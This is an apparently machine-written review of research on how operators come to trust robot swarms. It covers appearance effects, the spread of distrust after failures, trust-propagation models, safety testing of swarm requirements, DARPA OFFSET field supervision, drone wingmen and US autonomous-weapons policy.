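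The study is also too small to rule out an effect of motion. If ten people saw each kind, the effect would have to be very large, about 1.3 standard deviations, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Warmth, competence and finishing time

Miyauchi and colleagues varied a swarm's behaviour much more systematically. They simulated ten small wheeled robots in an arena 1.5 metres square, all of which had to find a target area and gather in it. A robot that found the area kept wandering for a set time while it sent the location to its neighbours, then went there itself. Combining five speeds, five separation distances and five sharing times gave 125 versions of the swarm, which took between 13 and 103 seconds to finish.

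Each of the 90 observers watched 15 versions and rated the group in each on seven-point scales for warmth (how friendly, approachable or cooperative it seemed) and competence (how capable, effective and intelligent it seemed). They also rated how much they would prefer each group as a team.

Observers rated swarms as warmer when the robots shared information for longer, and as more competent when the robots were farther apart. Both effects were modest. Increasing the sharing time from 0 to 16 seconds added about 0.7 points to warmth, and increasing the separation from 4 to 36 centimetres added about 0.6 points to competence. Observers often interpreted sharing as helping, although the robots were only following a timer. The robots' speed had no significant effect on either rating, even though it affected how soon the swarm finished.

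Miyauchi and colleagues then predicted team preference from competence, warmth and finishing time together. An increase of one standard deviation in competence raised predicted preference by 0.92, compared with 0.74 for warmth and 0.12 for a faster finish.

The comparison probably understates the importance of results, because good results can make a swarm seem more competent. If finishing one standard deviation faster raised perceived competence by 0.4 standard deviations, this would add 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.37 to preference, on top of the direct effect of 0.12, for a total of 0.49. The true indirect effect might be much smaller, since the robots' speed had no clear effect on perceived competence, but the data are also compatible with a difference in perceived competence of about half a point between the slowest and fastest robots.

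The weights for warmth and competence may also be too high because the same person gave all the ratings for a swarm within a few moments, so a generally good impression could have raised every score. Completion time came from the simulator, so the person's impression could not affect it.

In a second experiment, 16 people each controlled one of the ten robots and earned 50 pence for every successful round. Each person worked with 20 swarms, five from each combination of high or low warmth and high or low competence, as rated by the observers. The operators broadly agreed with the observers about which swarms were warm and which were competent. But they gave lower scores than the observers to swarms the observers had rated high on both traits, and higher scores to those rated low on both.

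Miyauchi and colleagues attribute this shift to people's involvement in the team, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Only about 11 observers had rated each swarm, so some of the high and low averages were partly due to chance. A new group of observers would probably also have given less extreme ratings, even without controlling any robots.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict could arise because people could judge the results more easily in some studies than in others. Someone using a cloakroom knows whether the right coat has come back, but a search operator sees a rising count of targets found and not the targets the robots missed. People may rely on appearance mainly when results are hard to judge, which would explain why alignment mattered more in the search experiments.

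The participants' viewpoint also differed. Someone watching a recording can't blame poor results on their own steering, but loses nothing by judging on a first impression. The researchers also asked for different judgements: trust at that moment, willingness to rely on the swarm later, or preference for it as a team. A person may prefer a friendly-looking swarm without expecting it to find more survivors.

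How a swarm looks to its operator depends partly on the display. In another experiment by Walker, 21 people steered 256 simulated robots past obstacles to a goal, using four displays. One showed every robot, one showed only an ellipse and a centre point, and two showed only a few leader robots, either spread evenly through the swarm or placed around its edge. Participants reached the goal about as quickly when they saw evenly spread leaders as when they saw every robot, yet they ranked the display with evenly spread leaders as the least helpful of the four. They ranked it below even the display with leaders around the edge, which gave the slowest times.

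Walker suggests that people may have trusted the swarm less when they saw only the evenly spread leaders. If so, a designer could lower an operator's trust by changing the display, even if the robots performed just as before. However, the experiment measured which displays participants preferred, not how much they trusted the swarm.

### Varying looks and results separately

None of these experiments varied a swarm's appearance and its results independently. This is fairly easy in a simulation, because the experimenter decides where to hide the targets. The same recording of a swarm crossing a field can be used for both a success and a failure. The swarm finds 40 targets if most are along its route, and 10 if most are elsewhere.

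The experimenter could change the swarm's appearance without changing its results by altering only the marks that show each robot's heading, not the robots' positions. Small random changes to the marks would make the flock look less aligned, but large ones would contradict the robots' visible movement and look like a display fault, so a pilot test would have to find a size of change that looks convincing.

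Each participant would see both aligned and disordered swarms succeed and fail. Using dozens of recordings would prevent one odd flight from deciding the outcome, as it might have in 2020. After each recording, participants would rate their trust, then choose between betting money on the swarm's next run and taking a fixed payment, which would help separate trust from liking.

The experimenter should also vary what participants know about the results. One group would see no count, a second would see the number of targets found, and a third would also see how many the swarm could have found on that route. If alignment affected trust only in the first two groups, a better display of results might be enough to correct the effect. If alignment had the same effect in all three, operators would probably need training.

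To measure calibration, the experimenter must also control how well the headings predict performance. Disordered headings would predict a poor next run for half the participants, who could learn this in practice trials, but would be unrelated to the next run for the other half. Well-calibrated participants would take the headings into account only if they were in the first group. Detecting an average difference of 0.3 standard deviations between a person's ratings of aligned and disordered swarms would require about 90 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Walker had in the trust experiment.

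## How trust spreads between robots and between operators

When part of a swarm fails, the operator has to judge whether the rest will fail too. If 10 of 40 search drones stop responding, the other 30 may be healthy or about to stop for the same reason. An operator who guesses wrong either recalls 30 healthy drones unnecessarily or loses all 40.

An operator with *component-specific trust* judges each part of a system by its own performance. An operator with *system-wide trust* treats the parts as one unit, so one failing part lowers trust in all of them. Researchers call the loss of trust in the working parts the *pull-down effect*.

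### Several aids, one of them faulty

The earliest experiments found component-specific trust. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. One of its three subsystems sometimes failed to act, but people went on trusting the other two (described in Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022, *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*).

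In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice had participants monitor aircraft gauges with automated aids. An unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one beside it. In this line of research, the reliable aid loses some trust, but usually less than the faulty one.

The effect can spread even between devices that have little in common. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* describes an online survey in which people imagined a flight where the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. They trusted the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screen less than people who imagined a flight without the error. In most cases, trust in these devices fell nearly as far as trust in the masks. This reaction is somewhat reasonable, since a passenger has little other evidence of how well the airline maintains its aircraft.

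Pull-down is also hard to prevent. Lopez and colleagues describe one experiment in which people received separate feedback on each component. They told the components apart but still trusted the reliable ones less when an unreliable one was present. In another experiment, four drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size produced as much system-wide trust as four that looked alike.

Lopez and colleagues tried giving each component its own voice. They had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or through a voice assistant. The controls in every room worked perfectly at first, then those in one room became only 60% reliable. Trust changed for every room among students who heard a single assistant for the whole house, but fell only for the faulty room among those who had a different assistant in each room.

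However, the number of voices did not affect the students' behaviour. Both groups used the faulty room's automation less and kept using the rest, so distrust could spread in their questionnaire answers without reducing their reliance on the other automation.

In a more demanding task, behaviour did follow trust. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two drones while also managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. People with several things to watch may find it harder to keep track of each machine's reliability separately, though nobody has compared the two tasks directly.

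### Trust in a damaged swarm

*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, published online in 2022 and in print in 2024, applied these ideas to swarms. Participants in an online study saw swarms in which different shares of the robots had failed, and rated their intention to rely on each swarm. Earlier experiments on asset degradation, as such failures are called, had given conflicting results. The new analysis controlled statistically for the number of targets each swarm found, and people still intended to rely less on swarms that had lost more robots.

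Participants also rated the more damaged swarms as less cohesive, less efficient at exploring, and worse at avoiding obstacles and finding targets. The researchers count the lower ratings for exploring and finding targets, along with the lower intention to rely on the swarm, as support for system-wide trust.

This is good evidence that damage lowers trust in a swarm, but weaker evidence that distrust spreads from broken robots to healthy ones. Participants rated the swarm as a whole, and a swarm that has lost a quarter of its robots is less useful even if the rest work perfectly.

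Suppose an operator's trust in each of 40 drones is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten drones fail, and trust in those ten drops to zero. If trust in the other 30 stays at 0.9, the average for the swarm falls to 0.675. If it falls to 0.7, the average is 0.525. Trust in the swarm drops in both cases, but only the second involves system-wide trust. Holding the number of targets constant doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the rating concerns a future mission, in which ten missing drones will matter however well the last mission went.

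Researchers would learn more by asking about the survivors alone. They could offer participants a choice between the 30 drones left from a damaged swarm and a new swarm of 30 with the same hardware and software, and tell them that an inspection had found the survivors undamaged. People with component-specific trust should have no preference, while people with system-wide trust should prefer the new swarm. The amount they would pay for it would measure the pull-down effect.

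### Thirteen fighter pilots

In a 2024 experiment, *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, Joseph Lyons and colleagues did ask about individual machines. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that 13 active and retired fighter pilots flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator, supervising four drones in each. In two scenarios every drone worked properly, and in the other four one drone made errors. The pilots had to report unusual behaviour and then choose one drone to strike a ground target.

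Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, written before data collection had finished, describes what appears to be the same experiment. The faulty drone lagged behind in the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset.

The pilots distinguished the unreliable drone from the reliable ones, and its presence did not significantly lower their trust in the others, though it required more mental effort from them. Lyons and colleagues had also given the drones two type names and suggested that the types had different capabilities, to see if this would help pilots keep them apart and so reduce the pull-down effect. The names made no significant difference, but they had little chance to, because the pull-down effect was not significant in this study.

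### Expertise, numbers or too few pilots

Dolan attributes the result to the pilots' experience. This is plausible, since much of the earlier research used students or members of the public, and someone who has flown in formation for years may see a lagging aircraft as a problem with that aircraft alone. But no novices flew the same scenarios, so the experiment can't show that expertise made the difference. The pilots' experience was also in flying fighters rather than supervising drones.

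The number of robots may matter too. A pilot can watch four drones, but *Detecting Swarm Degradation* found that people could not reliably tell when or how badly a simulated swarm had degraded. An operator who doesn't know which robots are broken can't distrust only those. However, pull-down can also occur in small groups. It appeared with four drones in one study reviewed by Lopez and colleagues, and with only two in Jackson's study.

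The fault was mild. A drone that falls behind and then catches up gives little reason to doubt its neighbours, and every pilot knew from the headset message which drone was at fault. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, participants often saw an aid that was wrong many times, or robots that never recovered.

Low statistical power alone could explain the result. If one drone failed in each of the four faulty scenarios, each pilot saw 12 healthy drones flying beside a faulty one and 8 flying in fault-free groups. The simplest way to test whether a faulty drone lowers trust in the healthy drones beside it is to calculate the difference between each pilot's average trust in those two sets. With 13 pilots, this test has an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of about 0.85 standard deviations of those differences. If the true drop were 0.4 standard deviations, the test would miss it about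 three times in four.

The experiment is therefore better evidence against a large pull-down effect among pilots than against a modest one. It doesn't contradict the swarm study, because people can trust a damaged group less while trusting each healthy member as much as before. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and other researchers need to replicate the findings. The most useful replication would put pilots and novices in the same simulator, with a fault serious enough to make either group worry about the other drones.

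### When one failure should count against all

Researchers usually treat system-wide trust as a bias. Lopez and colleagues cite a flight-simulation study in which people who adopted it performed worse with every subsystem, including the reliable ones. But system-wide trust is sometimes correct for a swarm, because forty robots that run the same software can share the same fault. A damaged motor in one robot, however, is very weak evidence about the other 39.

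Suppose there is a 5% chance that a swarm's software has a fault that gives each drone a 50% chance of crashing in smoke. Without that fault, each drone has a 2% chance of crashing in smoke because of a problem specific to that drone. Before any drone enters the smoke, the chance that a given drone will crash is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 4.4%.

The first drone goes in and crashes. The probability of a shared fault jumps from 5% to 57%, because a crash is so much more likely if the fault exists:

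(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.57.

The chance that the next drone will crash is now 29%. An operator is therefore right to lose trust in the other 39 drones because of one, and to hold them back.

If four drones had flown into the smoke together and only one had crashed, the other three would be evidence against a shared fault, and the chance of the next drone crashing would be about 9%. If engineers then found that the crashed drone had a worn motor unrelated to the smoke, only the three safe flights would count as evidence, and the risk for a drone that had not yet flown would fall to about 2.3%, roughly half the original 4.4%. So an operator needs to know why a robot failed and how many others have survived the same conditions.

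Hamdan and colleagues suggest varying the cause of robot failures in future experiments, for example by telling some participants that an enemy has corrupted the swarm's algorithms and others that the terrain has damaged some robots. Well-calibrated operators should lose much more trust in the surviving robots in the first case. Operators who lose the same amount in both cases would be reacting to the failures and ignoring their cause.

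Healthy robots can also depend on one another. A stuck robot misleads its flocking neighbours, a problem Trust-R tries to limit, so an operator has some reason to trust those neighbours less until the swarm isolates the stuck robot. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only if every subsystem works. Its operator should stop using all of them when one becomes unreliable, even if the others work perfectly.

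An interface could help by grouping robots according to what they share. For example, when a drone's camera fails, the display could highlight every other drone with the same camera model. Different colours and type names have not changed people's trust in experiments so far, but those labels showed only that the machines differed, not which faults they might have in common.

### How a colleague's report changes trust

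A long mission is likely to have several supervisors, working side by side or in shifts. An operator who starts a later shift has not seen the swarm's earlier work and relies on the previous operator's report. Trust then passes from one operator to the next, and it can be as badly calibrated as any other trust.

*TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) models how trust spreads between robots and between operators. Its Trust Inference and Propagation model extends Guo and Yang's earlier one, in which expected trust is α/(α + β), where α and β are the running totals of evidence for and against a robot. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* describes the extension as the first mathematical framework for trust in teams of several people and several robots.

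After working with a robot, a person updates the totals from direct experience:

new α = α + s·p and new β = β + f·(1 − p).

Here p is the share of the robot's decisions that were right, and s and f are the weights this person gives to success and failure.

When a colleague has worked with the robot instead, the person updates the totals from the colleague's report:

new α = α + ŝ·c·max(0, r − t) and new β = β + f̂·c·max(0, t − r).

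The colleague's reported trust in the robot is r, the person's own previous rating is t, and c is how much the person trusts the colleague. All three run from 0 to 1. A report above the person's own rating adds to α, and one below it adds to β. The weights ŝ and f̂ measure how strongly the person responds to good and bad reports, respectively.

In an invented example, two operators, Ana and Ben, share a red drone. Ana's totals are α = 6 and β = 4, so her trust is 0.60, and her weights are s = 1 and f = 2. In one session with Ana, the drone gets 9 out of 10 decisions right. Her α becomes 6 + 0.9 = 6.9 and her β becomes 4 + 0.2 = 4.2, so her trust rises to 6.9/11.1 = 0.62.

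Ben has the red drone in the next session, and afterwards he reports a trust of 0.90 in it. If Ana's trust in Ben is 0.8 and her ŝ is 5, her α grows by 5 × 0.8 × (0.90 − 0.62) = 1.12, to 8.02. Her trust in the drone is now 8.02/12.22, or about 0.66, though she has not seen it do anything since her last rating. If her trust in Ben were 0.2, the same report would have raised it to 0.63. If Ben had instead reported 0.30, with her trust in him at 0.8, her trust in the drone would have fallen to about 0.56, assuming that f̂ is also 5.

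Weighting by c makes some sense, but it gives Ben's report the same weight whether he has used the drone once or a hundred times. The model also ignores agreement. If Ben reports 0.62, the same as Ana's rating, neither total changes, although a second person's independent agreement should make her more certain.

The model can also count the same evidence twice. Ben's 0.90 may rest partly on an enthusiastic report that Ana gave him last week, and when he passes that score back to her, the model treats it as new evidence. Operators could avoid much of this by sharing the drone's record, such as 9 correct decisions out of 10, instead of a trust score, so that Ana could weigh the evidence herself.

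Guo and colleagues prove that trust converges after repeated direct and indirect experience, but not necessarily to the robot's actual reliability. With Ana's weights and no reports from others, her trust in a drone that is right 90% of the time would settle at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. Someone who gave successes twice the weight of failures would settle at 0.75 for a drone that is right only 60% of the time. If the two kept exchanging reports, their ratings would move closer together, regardless of whose were more accurate.

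### Testing the model on pairs of people

Guo and colleagues tested the model with 30 people in 15 pairs. Each pair had two simulated drones, a red one that was 90% accurate and a blue one that was 60% accurate. In each of 15 sessions, the computer randomly assigned one drone to each person. Participants visited ten locations per session and had three seconds at each to decide whether any of four camera views contained a threat. The drone highlighted any threat it detected. Part of the participants' pay depended on the pair's joint score, which gave them a reason to be honest with each other.

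After each session, participants saw how many correct choices they and their own drone had made. They rated their trust in that drone and sent the rating to their partner. Then they rated the partner's drone and the partner.

Guo and colleagues compared their model with a version that ignores reports:

| Root mean square error (trust from 0 to 1) | Red drone | Blue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience and reports | 0.057 | 0.082 |
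| Direct experience only | 0.085 | 0.107 |

The full model fitted the ratings significantly better for both drones. For a few participants, whose trust swung back and forth, it captured only the general trend.

These errors measure how closely each model matches the ratings it was fitted to, which favours the more flexible model. The full model has six adjustable numbers for each pair of person and drone, the simpler one has four, and each pair has only 16 ratings. Because the simpler model is the full one with ŝ and f̂ set to zero, the full model should almost always fit at least as well. Its formula for reports also includes the participant's previous rating, which the simpler model doesn't use. A fairer comparison would fit both models to the first ten sessions and test their predictions on the last five.

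The simpler model was also easy to beat because it can't change its estimate of a drone during sessions in which the participant worked with the other one, which made up about half the experiment. Participants' only information about the absent drone was their partner's rating, so it's not surprising that they used it. An operator who can watch the whole swarm on a shared screen may pay less attention to a colleague's opinion.

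The model assumes that people tell each other the truth and that a single number can express their trust. Reports may also spread differently among teammates who know each other well. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) compares friends with strangers. If friends trust each other more than strangers do, the model predicts that they will also influence each other more, whether that helps or harms.

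Applying the model to a swarm would require choosing between the two kinds of trust. The model keeps separate totals for each robot, so a bad session with the blue drone doesn't directly affect trust in the red one. Modelling component-specific trust this way would require 2,400 parameters for 10 operators and 40 robots. Treating the swarm as a single robot would reduce that to 60, but every failure would then lower trust in the whole swarm. Neither version can represent an operator who loses trust in all the drones after a software fault but in only one after a motor breaks.

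### Assigning tasks by trust

In *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024) use trust as part of the basis for deciding who does what in a team of several people and robots. Their Expectation Confirmation Trust model uses ideas from a theory of consumer satisfaction, in which people judge a product by comparing it with what they expected.

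The model first sets an expectation E from the robot's skill and the task's complexity, then updates trust T from the actual performance P:

E = skill × (1.2 − 0.1 × (complexity − 1)),

new T = T + a·tanh(b(P − E)).

The tanh function flattens out for large surprises, so no single task can change trust by more than a. The base value of a is 0.05, but a increases after a run of successes and shrinks when results are erratic. A small decay then reduces trust, mostly after failures or inconsistent work.

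Suppose a robot with a skill of 0.8 attempts a task of complexity 3, so that E = 0.8. If trust starts at 0.70, a is 0.05 and b is 1, a performance of 1 raises trust to about 0.71 and a performance of 0.3 lowers it to about 0.68, before any decay. The model calculates trust separately for competence, reliability and adaptability, then combines the three. Highly trusted robots receive the harder tasks. A robot can decline a task if trust in it is too low, if a teammate is much better suited, or if switching to a new kind of task would require too many resources.

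The published formula can lower trust in a good robot even when its work is flawless. A robot with a skill of 0.9 on the simplest task is expected to perform at 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, but performance can't exceed 1, so the robot always falls short unless the software caps the expectation.

Obi and colleagues ran the model in a simulated search-and-rescue mission with ten sites to deal with. They compared it with five existing trust models and with a team that used none, running each combination 50 times:

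| | 2 people, 2 robots | 5 people, 5 robots | 10 people, 10 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, no trust model | 19% | 41% | 62% |
| Success rate, five existing models | 19–20% | 39–41% | 60–64% |
| Success rate, new model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Total distance, most other methods (m) | under 50 | 100–125 | 242–251 |
| Total distance, new model (m) | 639 | 1,080 | 1,664 |

The new model's perfect scores probably have little to do with trust. The five existing models performed almost exactly like the team with no trust model, which suggests that tracking trust hardly mattered in this simulation. The team that used the new model was busy 100% of the time. The other teams were busy 12 to 15% of the time and covered so little ground that they must have spent most of the mission waiting. The new model also increases an agent's skill after each success, an advantage the other models apparently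 lacked.

All that activity led to more collisions. In the largest team the collision rate was 42.8, about three times the next highest. Obi and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and suggest that the model may still suit urgent missions. With real drones, collisions at that rate would soon leave the team fewer robots to assign.

The comparison included Guo and colleagues' model, but it may have left out the model's most distinctive part, reports from teammates, which Obi and colleagues describe as an optional addition. The people were also simulated. Every agent began with a trust of 0.7, where a real team would use human ratings, and nobody checked whether the updates resemble how people's trust changes. Guo and colleagues' ratings would allow a first check, since they show how 30 people revised their trust in a good drone and a poor one over 15 sessions.

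## Supervising swarms in the field: operator limits, testing and assurance

Operators often misjudge how well a swarm is working, and they can pass a misjudgement on to whoever takes over. It might therefore be safer to rely less on their impressions and have engineers specify what a swarm must and must not do, test whether it complies, and build in limits that hold whatever the operator thinks of the robots.

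*Trustworthy Swarms* (2023) reviews this work alongside research on swarms' technical properties, such as robustness, and on how people monitor and control them. Testing can't replace sound technical properties or human monitoring and control. For example, a tested limit is of little use if the operator can't tell when the swarm has left the test conditions.

### Testing one requirement

Existing safety standards for robots cover individual machines but not the behaviour that arises when many of them interact. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a six-stage process for swarms. Developers define the scope, write safety requirements, decide what test data they need, design the behaviour, verify it and deploy it. They return to an earlier stage whenever they find a problem.

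One example is a swarm that runs a cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 people. Robots must stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of an attendee, and fewer than 10% of them may stand still outside the delivery area at any time. Some requirements apply to a swarm with faults, which is realistic because a large swarm will often include a few broken robots.

A precise requirement can still be impossible to test. One requirement allows high-impact collisions to increase by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the swarm loses communication. To measure such a small change, testers would have to count about eight million collisions with the fault and eight million without it. The same list of requirements allows a healthy swarm fewer than one high-impact collision a day, so counting the eight million without the fault would take more than eight million days of operation.

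The rule that the swarm must not block the fire exit is much easier to test. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) translates it into two requirements. No robot may enter a red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres at the exit, and no more than one may enter the amber zone, a 50-centimetre margin around the red zone.

The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and 10 in a more realistic one that modelled friction and collisions. Each trial lasted 200 seconds, with five robots looking for three carriers in an arena 3.7 metres square. They used the results to build mathematical models of the swarm, then ran a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. For the simple simulator, the checker found a sequence of events that put a robot in the red zone at step 11. Finally, the researchers ran five trials with real robots and tracked them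 with cameras.

The swarm broke both requirements in the realistic simulator and on the real floor:

| Average time per 200-second trial | Realistic simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |

The failure is unsurprising because the robots wandered at random and apparently nothing in their rules referred to the exit. The red zone covers about 11.5% of the floor, so if five robots were scattered at random across it, at least one would be in the zone 46% of the time, or about 91 seconds in 200. The real robots did slightly better than this, probably because they started on the far side of the arena.

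More worryingly, the simulator underestimated the time in the red zone by more than a third, so a design that barely passed in simulation might fail in the cloakroom. Some of the gap may be due to chance, because there were only ten simulated trials and five real ones. The cameras also lost sight of individual robots for up to 23 seconds at a time.

### Checking the requirement while the swarm runs

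Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a Bluetooth beacon at the exit and redesigning the robots to avoid it. Each robot could also check, several times a second, whether it still has room to stop before the red zone. It needs a distance of

e + vτ + v²/(2a),

where e is the possible error in its position, v its speed, τ the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration.

The cloakroom robots can reach 2 metres per second. If they brake at 4 metres per second squared, stopping from that speed takes half a metre, the full width of the amber zone, which leaves no room for delay or error. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a position error of 10 centimetres, a robot would have to enter the amber zone at no more than about 1.15 metres per second.

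When the check fails, the robot can stop if it is outside the red zone, but if it is inside it has to leave, because stopping there would block the exit. The check can also conflict with other requirements, such as the rule that fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still for more than ten seconds. In a swarm of five, one stopped robot is 20% of the swarm and breaks that rule. Designers have to decide in advance which requirement takes priority, and here it should clearly be keeping the fire exit unblocked.

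The limit of one robot in the amber zone is harder to enforce, because no robot can check it alone. Robots would have to signal by radio when they enter, or an overhead camera would have to count them. The check would then fail if the radio or the camera failed.

### Conditions that nobody tested

One objection to this approach is that engineers can test only for conditions they have thought of, so someone still has to judge the rest. *AERoS* partly accepts this objection. It expects the tests to differ from everyday use and asks developers to log the differences they anticipate.

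*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgement over autonomous weapons, beginning with a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. But people under pressure also make terrible mistakes, as the title suggests. An operator improves safety only if he or she has information the robots lack and can act on it in time.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence on whether operators can supervise swarms outside the laboratory comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the programme's final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Small drones and ground robots searched a mock town for targets, hazards and information, all represented by printed tags. A commander in a virtual-reality headset started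 parts of a prepared mission plan or gave new orders, such as to survey a building.

The robots planned their own routes, but a central dispatcher could choose suitable robots for each order. This made the group more centralised than a flock that follows only local rules.

Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with "Yes!" In the shift they describe most fully, the team had 91 real robots ready, and the commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team later added 30 virtual robots, and the commander deployed 103 different robots, real and virtual, though they were not all moving at once. In the final shift, the team had 140 real robots in the launch area, but two commanders shared the work.

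A support crew watched for safety, swapped batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and looked after the dispatcher. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. The result shows what experts can do with such a crew, and a newly trained operator may manage much less.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes RISE, another OFFSET system, and uses the same exercise to examine whether one operator can command more than 150 vehicles.

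### How hard the commanders worked

An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. It classified 377 of 12,181 estimates as overload, or 3.1%. (Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.)

This average hides some difficult periods. Important visitors watched the start of one shift, and the team wanted as many robots as possible in the air:

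| | While visitors watched | Rest of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Workload estimates | 432 | 1,216 |
| Classified as overload | 16.2% | 4.7% |
| Average workload (0–100) | 54.9 | 48.9 |

When robots blocked one another, commanders usually waited for them to sort themselves out. With visitors watching, this commander stepped in sooner, and the extra orders contributed to the overload. Neglect benevolence can be hard to practise in the field, in this case because waiting looked like failure in front of an audience.

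The workload figures are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so for visual workload the researchers used an average from a model of one person supervising one drone. This could hide overload when the commander had the most to look at. Stress also raised the commanders' heart rates, which probably made their physical workload look higher than it was.

The commanders' own accounts are more useful for design. Both found it hard work to pick robots one by one. One felt "red lined" when unable to trust the system to choose them. The dispatcher treated real and virtual drones alike, and at one point the commander had to launch only virtual ones because a real one could have endangered the safety crew.

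That distrust was well calibrated, because the commander knew about a danger that the software did not account for. This supports the argument for human judgement, but engineers could turn the commander's knowledge into a requirement that no real drone may launch while people are in the area. A built-in lock that enforced this requirement would be safer than relying on a tired person to pick drones from a list.

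Another problem was that the display was at times at least half a minute behind, and the team went on giving orders. "We were flying blind," the commander said. An operator in that position still has authority over the swarm but little basis for using it well.

Testing had not ruled out a failure in strong wind. On a day with gusts of 28 miles per hour, stronger than any the team had flown in, the commander first tested two drones, including one of an older model. Almost an hour later, the team launched a full mission, and drones of that older model began to fall from the sky. The leading explanation was that the wind had tilted them beyond a configured limit. The commander tried to recall all the drones of that model, which was sensible because they probably shared the fault.

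*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) describes how the team tested for congestion and tried to reduce it before the exercise. Congestion was a serious risk because the team aimed to launch 250 vehicles from a small area. The team later used field data to help check whether simulation was a valid way to study the problem.

### Pilots with drone wingmen

Military operators in 2026 each control far fewer drones, but often while flying an aircraft. Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, reports that in October an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 drone for the first time. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot gave the drone high-level directions and did not steer it by hand.

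This shows that the link between pilot and drone works, but it is little evidence of how a pilot would manage several drones in combat. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes plans for a harder test, Exercise Emerald Flag.

In December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in US Air Force acquisition, warned that operators already face more than they can handle in real time. Once the drones and sensors are connected, he said, "we risk drowning people in the data". *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports proposed ratios of three to eight drones per crewed fighter, but says it is unclear how many the Air Force expects one person to manage. The Air Force wants the first drones in service around the end of the decade and at least 500 by 2032.

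The ratio matters because each additional drone takes up more of the pilot's time. If each drone needs a ten-second decision every two minutes, three drones take up 25% of the pilot's time and eight take up 67%, not counting time spent looking at other aircraft. At that rate, a hundred robots making separate requests would need more than eight people. The OFFSET commanders, who did not also have an aircraft to fly, managed such numbers by giving orders to groups.

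Manufacturers promise to solve the problem with better displays. *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026) describes a BAE Systems helmet display designed to make a pilot a one-person command centre. Only tests that measure pilots' errors and workload can show whether the helmet achieves this. The same is true of SwarmMaster, a system from the French company Thales that underwent flight trials in 2026.

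In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, Stassis (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, expects simulations and exercises to raise operators' trust in the drones. Simulations and exercises should also lower trust where the drones perform badly. An exercise that makes pilots more confident without showing them how the drones fail could produce overtrust. In the simulator experiment with 13 fighter pilots, a single faulty drone among four increased mental effort.

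The US military is reorganising around autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in autumn 2026, and about two months later an internal memo set deadlines for the next steps (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### What the rules require of human judgement

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023. According to the US Department of Defense's official summary, designers must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. People who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The weapons must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

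The policy requires both testing and "appropriate levels" of human judgement, which could mean that a person approves every target, or that a commander approves a mission and the swarm does the rest. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses a further gap, the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

The rules may also be changing. In June, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about a presidential memorandum ordering an update to procedures under the directive. He worried that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement.

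A Senate defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but does not specify what that judgement involves, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill, which had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it, would also put some of the directive's testing rules into law.

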